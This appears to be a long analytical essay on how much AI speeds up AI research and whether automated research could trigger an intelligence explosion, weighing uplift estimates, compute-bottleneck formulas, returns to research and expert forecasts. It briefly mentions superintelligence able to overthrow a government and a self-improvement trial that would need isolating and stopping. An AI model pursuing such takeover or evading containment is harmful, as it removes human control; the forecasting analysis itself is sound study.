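A model that was better at the same tasks would add little speed. Even if AI did its 60% of the work instantly, the researcher would be only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would still take 40 of the original 100 hours.

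A company whose researchers each work 2.2 times as fast may not do 2.2 times as much research. People still have to agree on what to do, avoid repeating one another's experiments and check the results. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude now also reviews every proposed change, but the company found that these reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

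If the company loses nothing at this stage, it now has 2.2 times as much research labour but the same chips for running experiments. If the rate of algorithmic progress grows as labour to the power 0.4, progress will be 2.2^0.4, or about 1.4, times as fast.

Better algorithms are also only one source of better models. Companies train each generation with more computing power, and faster researchers do not make the supply of chips grow faster. If algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, overall progress speeds up by only about 25%.

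The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* applies the same reasoning to the leading companies. It estimates that AI makes their engineers 1.6 times as fast but speeds up AI progress by only 15% to 20%.

### What counts as a faster researcher

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a strict definition of uplift, which he calls serial labour acceleration. It is the factor by which a company's employees would have to speed up everything they do to make up for losing all their AI assistance.

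A fourfold serial acceleration is worth much more than having four times as many employees, because some work has to happen in sequence. It is also different from how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI, because people would not have chosen the same work. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Without Claude, the company would have been unlikely to assign someone to that job for four years.

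In July 2026 Kwa estimated serial acceleration at Anthropic with the formula described earlier, which converts the eightfold rise in merged code into an uplift of about 2.8. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, and that AI helps only with coding. The last assumption is cautious, because the uplift would be about 3.2 if AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast.

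The estimate depends little on how well coding can substitute for other research work. If coding is a very good substitute, researchers should now spend about 95% of their time on it and be 4.2 times as fast at it, which gives an uplift of about 3.1. If it is a poor substitute, they should spend about 17% of their time coding and be 23 times as fast, which gives 2.75. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most have doubled, because researchers would have had to put the time they saved on coding into the other work.

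The assumption about the value of code is much weaker. Correcting for wordier code and for smaller gains on the most important code lowers the uplift to around 2. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the rise in code per person, because most of the rise came after AI was already writing most of the code. Code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level by late 2025, then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters, although the newer models did not seem much wordier.

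Much of the new code may also come from Cadillac tasks, unimportant jobs that people do only because AI has made them quick. Kwa thinks such code might be 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. Researchers may write too much of it because coding with AI is fun.

Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agrees that 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Neither has the data to settle this, but Anthropic does. It could take samples of old and new code, have an AI system delete every unnecessary line from both, and compare how much is left.

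### From uplift to a progress multiplier

Greenblatt worked out what the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll about Mythos Preview would imply if it were a true serial acceleration. His formula for progress in algorithms is:

pace of algorithmic progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Here a value of 1 means the level without AI assistance. The exponents add up to 1 because doubling the speed of both the researchers and their experiments should double the speed of research. If researchers worked four times as fast with no extra chips, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

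He thinks a true fourfold acceleration is very unlikely and estimates the real figure at about 1.55, which by the same formula would make AI progress less than 20% faster. If he came to believe the fourfold figure, his median forecast for AI that automates coding would shorten from about four years to 1.3 years, mostly because he would conclude that models were already more advanced than he had thought, and less because he would expect faster progress.

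The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Over that range, a fourfold acceleration makes AI progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace differ even more. Greenblatt's estimate is a factor of about 5.3, and he thinks the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give around 8. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which would be a factor of 40 if its poll were literally correct. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that number and wants Anthropic to publish the reasoning behind it.

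By Greenblatt's formula, Kwa's basic uplift estimate of 2.8 makes algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast. This may explain why Anthropic said in April that AI's contribution was well short of doubling its pace, even if its researchers were more than twice as fast. Kwa does not find this gap between researcher speed and progress reassuring, because the company's computing power is growing too. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while uplift rose to 3.5, Anthropic would be putting about five times as much effective effort into research, with AI's help accounting for only a doubling. Some of that growth would be needed to maintain the present pace, because improvements get harder to find.

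Another way to estimate the exponent is from a company's accounts. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, the exponent on labour equals labour's share of the budget. Suppose it spends 40% on researchers and 60% on computing power. Hiring 1% more researchers then costs 0.4% of the budget. If this raised research output by more than 0.4%, the company should buy fewer chips and hire more people until the switch no longer raised output. Researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models by one estimate, which would suggest an exponent of about a third. But if the company has misjudged the value of people or chips, an exponent estimated from its accounts will be wrong too.

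We can also work backward from Anthropic's overall pace. If AI really made its researchers 12 times as fast and this doubled the pace of progress, the exponent would be about 0.28, because 12^0.28 is 2. (This exponent covers all the losses between the researcher and the finished model.) But other combinations fit the same doubling:

| True uplift | Exponent that turns it into a doubling | Further speed-up if uplift then rose tenfold |
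|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.28 | 1.9 times |
| 6 | 0.39 | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 0.50 | 3.2 times |
| 2.5 | 0.76 | 5.7 times |

If the doubling is real and AI caused it, a smaller uplift today would therefore be more reason to worry about a fast takeoff, because modest help from AI would have been enough to double the pace, and further help could have a much larger effect. If AI caused only 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, the exponents are lower, and the one for a twelvefold uplift falls to about 0.2.

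The existing data don't show which row is right, because the uplift figures are largely self-reported. METR (2026) notes that surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, but finds it hard to say how much larger.

The exponent on labour also affects estimates of whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If returns to research are about 1, as they assume, progress accelerates by itself only if each point raises research effort by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Even if uplift rose from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, the gain would average about 9% a point. With an exponent of 0.4, total research effort would have grown by an average of only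 about 3.5% a point. However, Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point has been increasing.

### Whether computing power sets a ceiling

With a fixed exponent, progress keeps getting faster as a company adds AI researchers, even if it never buys another chip. Many sceptics expect the pace to reach a ceiling instead. They argue that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and that past a certain point more or smarter researchers would just be waiting for chips.

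Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a precise version of this argument before trying to answer it. The argument uses a standard formula from economics:

pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute is the computing power for experiments, and ρ measures how well labour can replace it. Compute and labour both equal 1 today. When ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes a power law with an exponent of one half, which has no ceiling.

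Economists' estimates of ρ for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. If these estimates apply to AI research, software progress could become at most 2 to 100 times as fast as today, depending on the estimate, even with unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of about −0.4 from American manufacturing, which limits progress to about 6 times today's speed.

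The formula also shows why present-day evidence is of so little help. These are the speeds it gives when computing power stays fixed:

| Growth in research labour | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |

With ten times today's research labour, the possible results are too similar for any current measurement to tell apart, but with a million times, they range from a brisk speed-up in progress to an explosion.

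Forethought thinks the economists' estimates are a poor guide to AI research. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a millionfold change means extrapolating far beyond the data. They also describe what happens when a business hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

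Better researchers could also get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully, stopping failing ones early and testing ideas on smaller models. As algorithms improve, a company can run more experiments of a given kind with the same computing power.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that better algorithms do not allow more of them, because companies use the savings to train more capable models. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of computing power. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed. The lack of a slowdown is good evidence against a strict limit, but not against a partial one, because companies also hired many more researchers during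 those years.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the borrowed estimates with one from AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024. For each 1% that researchers' pay rose relative to the price of computing power, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. A figure above 1% means that companies can readily replace researchers with computing power, or the reverse, so this result suggests that limited computing power would not put a ceiling on progress.

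But the companies were also training larger models, which may have forced them to run larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell from 2.6 to roughly zero. Taken literally, this means extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these experiments. In that case, software alone could produce an explosion only if new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

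The two results support opposite forecasts, and the data are too poor to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, while Forethought argues that the worldwide number fell sharply. The ratio itself is also doubtful, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but a changing one could invalidate both results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

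Progress could also fade without a hard ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill consider a power law with an exponent of about two thirds on computing power and one third on labour. Each doubling of AI labour then produces only about a third as many doublings of software capability as it would if labour were the only input. This lowers their estimate of the returns to research to below 1, the threshold under which progress fades in the growth model.

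A shortage of chips might matter again when a company trains its next model. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore be of little use until training runs grow, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could discover algorithms that their company could not yet use.

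Much of the dispute depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and AI might find ways to improve these predictions, but small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow. Tadepalli's model of an explosion leaves out experiments, so a company could meet all the model's conditions and still run short of computing power. METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that was likely to stop progress within a year, but a limit that only takes effect at several times the present pace might not be visible yet.

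Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that computing power limits an explosion only in its later stages. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. That range reasonably summarizes an argument based mostly on analogy and the judgement of AI researchers, but it depends on ρ, which nobody has measured well in AI research.

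Companies could better measure how much progress depends on researchers and on computing power. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen budgets of computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well. Replacing some of the people with AI agents would make these experiments cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster they would make progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If they said that twice the researchers would make progress 1.3 times as fast, the exponent on labour would be about 0.38.

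However, a company could learn almost nothing about a ceiling from managers' answers about doubling labour. In Forethought's formula, doubling labour makes progress 1.38 times as fast if the ceiling is about 6 times the current pace, and 1.41 times as fast if there is no ceiling. With 100 times as much labour, progress is 3.9 times as fast with that ceiling and 10 times as fast without one. A company could look for a difference that large by giving some teams 100 times as many agents while holding their computing power for experiments fixed.

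## Whether today's pace predicts the pace after automation

A company that gave some teams 100 times as many agents would learn how its research responds to extra labour while people still choose the projects and judge the results. Takeoff speed depends on what happens after AI systems take over that work too, and no company has reached that point. To estimate what will happen then, forecasters measure how past software progress responded to research effort and assume that AI researchers will get similar returns.

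### Estimating r from past research

In the growth model, progress after full automation speeds up if r, the returns to research, is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

To estimate r, researchers pick an area of software, count how many times its efficiency doubled over some period, and divide by the number of times cumulative research effort doubled. Forethought starts with computer vision, where Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, which implies that cumulative effort doubled roughly every 12 or 13 months. The 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.8 to 2.4, so the data fit both an explosion and a slowdown.

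Epoch made similar estimates for four other areas. The table shows what each value of r would mean for AI research in the growth model if AI did all the work on a fixed number of chips and the first doubling took 4.5 months, which is about how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

| Area of software | Central estimate of r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
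|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer | never |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 6% shorter | about 5.5 years |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 18% shorter | just under 2 years |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data it needs) | 1.6 | 23% shorter | about 1.5 years |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 39% shorter | about 10 months |

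Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of the five to frontier AI. It adds that Epoch, in a preliminary analysis, estimated that r for language models is at least as high.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is a September 2026 paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes a slowdown.

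From the averages of these estimates, the paper calculates that progress would become ten times as fast as today's within about 17 months of full automation. But those averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is odd, because the paper warns that researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same r, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months if doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, and about three years if it raised the pace by half.

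### Why critics find the evidence thin

The areas in the table are much narrower than the job of building a better AI researcher. Their records are also short, covering ten years for vision and only about four for reinforcement learning.

Research effort is hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the authors who had published papers in each area, but a better vision program may owe as much to chip designers or to people working on language. If efficiency doubled 10 times while the number of authors, added up over the years, doubled 7 times, r would be about 1.4. But if the number of outside contributors grew faster, and the true effort doubled 11 times, r would be about 0.9. Counting researchers too broadly can also cause errors.

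Computing power grew quickly throughout these periods, and some of the progress that the estimates attribute to research may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have fewer such discoveries to make, so r would be lower than the historical estimates.

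The value of r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to reason or use tools. The estimates also measure how cheaply a company can train a model of a given ability, and it is unclear how such savings translate into extra researchers. If a company spends the savings on a more capable model, the gain could be larger than an increase in headcount alone would bring, because many mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one.

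All these data come from research by people, whose numbers grow slowly. Economists have tested the underlying equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year. Applying these equations to a workforce that might grow a thousandfold in a year assumes that copies of one model add to each other's work the way different people do.

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, which is a reason to lean slightly towards acceleration. But r must eventually fall below 1, when software nears physical limits, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

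### The case that progress will keep speeding up

People who expect an explosion point to the size of the workforce that automation would create, as well as to r. The September paper estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a possible tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands of researchers frontier companies now employ. This calculation assumes that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's models, which may be too optimistic for the first ones.

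Another argument in the paper is that progress would presumably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed, so it would be surprising if a vast increase in their number or speed made little difference. But a company whose chips are already busy can gain little from adding staff, even if losing staff would hurt it badly.

The paper has partial answers to other obstacles. Internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028, but models can learn from their own attempts wherever a computer can check the result, and AI research has many such tasks. Training runs can take three months or more, but a company can improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again. For tasks that resist automation, the paper cites a July 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which progress can still explode if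 AI takes over the remaining tasks in software and hardware research fast enough. According to the paper, there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, and little on which tasks will resist automation.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), and writes that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Earlier in 2026 Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the main argument. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research also has many easy discoveries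 left for a persistent enough system. I find this more convincing about how an acceleration would start than about how long it would last, because easy discoveries run out.

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed forecast. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly shorter forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had started to use coding uplift as well as time horizons, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have.

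METR's report on Anthropic then changed their minds within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
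|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

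Most of these methods use evidence from Anthropic, and some depend on employees' reports of their own speed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The simplest methods are conservative because they extend recent trends without allowing for any further speed-up from automation.

These dates also concern when AI takes over the research, not how fast progress would be afterwards. The more relevant forecast for that speed is a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Anyone who expects both milestones in 2027 expects the takeoff between them to last less than a year.

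There is some reason to doubt the full model here. By METR's figures, AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and in August even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup at least that large by November. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. The world may be on one of those paths, or the model may be wrong in a way that makes its later predictions wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error but reached no strong conclusion.

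### The case for brakes

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models now help build better models. In the March 2026 article *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert argues that this process loses too much along the way for its gains to compound, and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Part of this argument is that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's score on one test. Lambert thinks the best researchers instead make many ideas work together in one model without spoiling what it already does well. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. When he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, there was great excitement about AutoML, software that searched for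 better model designs, but the software never changed his job.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher can benefit greatly from three or four, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

Here p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel and n is the number of agents. If p is 90%, ten agents make the project 5.3 times as fast, 100 make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast. Copies of the same model also tend to produce similar ideas, so adding more may mostly add repetition.

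Finally, people will keep deciding who gets the chips. Lambert doubts that any company will let agents use billions of dollars' worth of computing power as they like.

Much of this is an argument that full automation is further away than it seems. If AI could do the whole job, including the messy parts, nobody would have to think of 300 tasks a day for it. A reader commenting on an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, similarly argued that forecasts of very large speed-ups assume AI that beats people at AI research as a whole. Even after full automation, though, copies might still duplicate one another's work, and the agents would still compete for chips. These parts of Lambert's case bear most directly on takeoff speed.

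Lambert's forecasting record is mixed so far. In April 2025 he expected plenty of progress but no obvious acceleration, and METR's findings at Anthropic count against that. In March 2026 he expected AI tools to improve every step of the work and bring at least a year of rapid progress, followed by a slowdown unless someone found a fundamentally new method.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule it out, because r can be above 1 even when each doubling takes more work than the last.

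Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, mainly objects that the evidence is too weak for such a dramatic claim. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. In the same conversation, Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

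Erdil's definition of an explosion requires the feedback loop to run on roughly fixed chips and data, through many tenfold improvements, until it delivers something like ten years of progress in six months. Progress could become three times as fast, cause widespread alarm and then level off without counting as an explosion. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance of such an explosion is serious enough to need a plan.

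### What AI researchers expected in 2025

AI researchers are also divided on this question. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 people identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to such AI through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out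 research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but have trouble recognising the good ones.

People inside the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics described a culture where scepticism is rewarded and people remember decades of broken promises about AI. Each group also had reason to distrust the other, because believers tend to join the companies, and the companies benefit from impressing investors.

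The sample is too small and too selective to estimate the odds of an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts, including links to an AI safety training programme. The interviews also predate the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

### Why new data may not settle the dispute

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants with strong views formed two groups. One expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Each view came with its own assumptions about how AI research works, so Toner and colleagues concluded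 that new data might not resolve the dispute, and that it might be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or rule one out.

METR's report has since provided a test of this conclusion. The AI Futures Project took a doubling of Anthropic's pace as a sign that an explosion was about a year away. But the same doubling also fits Lambert's forecast of a rapid year followed by a slowdown. People expect the gains to continue if they attribute them to a feedback loop, and to end if they attribute them to fixing an inefficient process.

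One interviewee told Field and colleagues to watch for AI that gives researchers a tenfold uplift. Anthropic's staff now report a twelvefold uplift in informal polls, but hardly anyone believes the number, so the milestone has not settled anything about takeoff speed.

Still, CSET's conclusion was somewhat too pessimistic, because METR's report did change minds, including at the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that most people should have moved their forecasts months earlier. Most of these changes were to earlier forecast dates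 for automation. The report was much less informative about what happens after automation, and three weeks after it came out Erdil still thought the evidence for a software explosion was insufficient.

### Observations that would separate the views

Waiting to see who is right would be a weak test. Kokotajlo gave an explosion before 2029 at least 2.5 times the probability that Erdil did, and Erdil gave no explosion by then at least 1.6 times the probability that Kokotajlo did. Neither outcome would show that the forecaster who had thought it less likely had reasoned badly, and an explosion would settle the question too late to be useful.

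A better test is whether equal gains in software take less and less time while computing power stays fixed. If the first gain after full automation takes 4.5 months, an r of 1.4 means the next three take 3.7, 3.0 and 2.5 months. With an r of 0.7, they take 6.1, 8.2 and 11 months. The two forecasts would be easy to tell apart by the third gain.

Before full automation, shrinking intervals are much weaker evidence. Companies keep buying chips and choose release dates partly for commercial reasons, so the intervals should be measured between equal gains in efficiency rather than between product launches. Automation itself also causes a temporary speed-up. If AI's share of the work rises from 50% to 90%, the share left to people shrinks from half to a tenth, and research could become up to five times as fast even if r were well below 1.

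A company could get an earlier answer by setting aside a fixed group of chips, letting agents use them to build several generations of small models, and timing each generation. Lambert would have difficulty explaining the result if each generation took less time than the last over four or five generations, while lengthening times would be evidence against an explosion. The result might not carry over to the largest models. The trial would also be a small version of the process that worries people, so the company would need to isolate it and be ready to stop it.

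The experiments described earlier, which vary labour and computing power separately, would also test Lambert's claim about parallel agents, but only on a large scale. Compare Amdahl's law, with 90% of the work done in parallel, with a simple rule in which the pace rises as the square root of the number of agents:

| Number of agents | Amdahl's law | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 times as fast | 3.2 times as fast |
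| 100 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 32 |

With ten agents, progress is faster under the rule that has a ceiling, so a small trial could easily lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. To use the results in a forecast, they would also need to know how companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI researchers. The September paper recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report this breakdown.

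How companies divide their computing power between research and serving customers is another clue. In 2025 Lambert predicted that the share for research would fall relative to the share for customers. He argued that companies would put research first if AI research sped up further AI research. One of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to do this, because $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. But a company that needs to show investors growing revenue might keep serving customers even if it believed research would speed itself up, so a rising research share would be more informative than a falling one.

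The two sides also disagree about where the next big idea will come from. Lambert expects AI to refine existing methods but doubts it will invent a successor to them. A central part of his case would fail if an AI system proposed a new training method as important as the move to reasoning models and chose the experiments that showed it worked.
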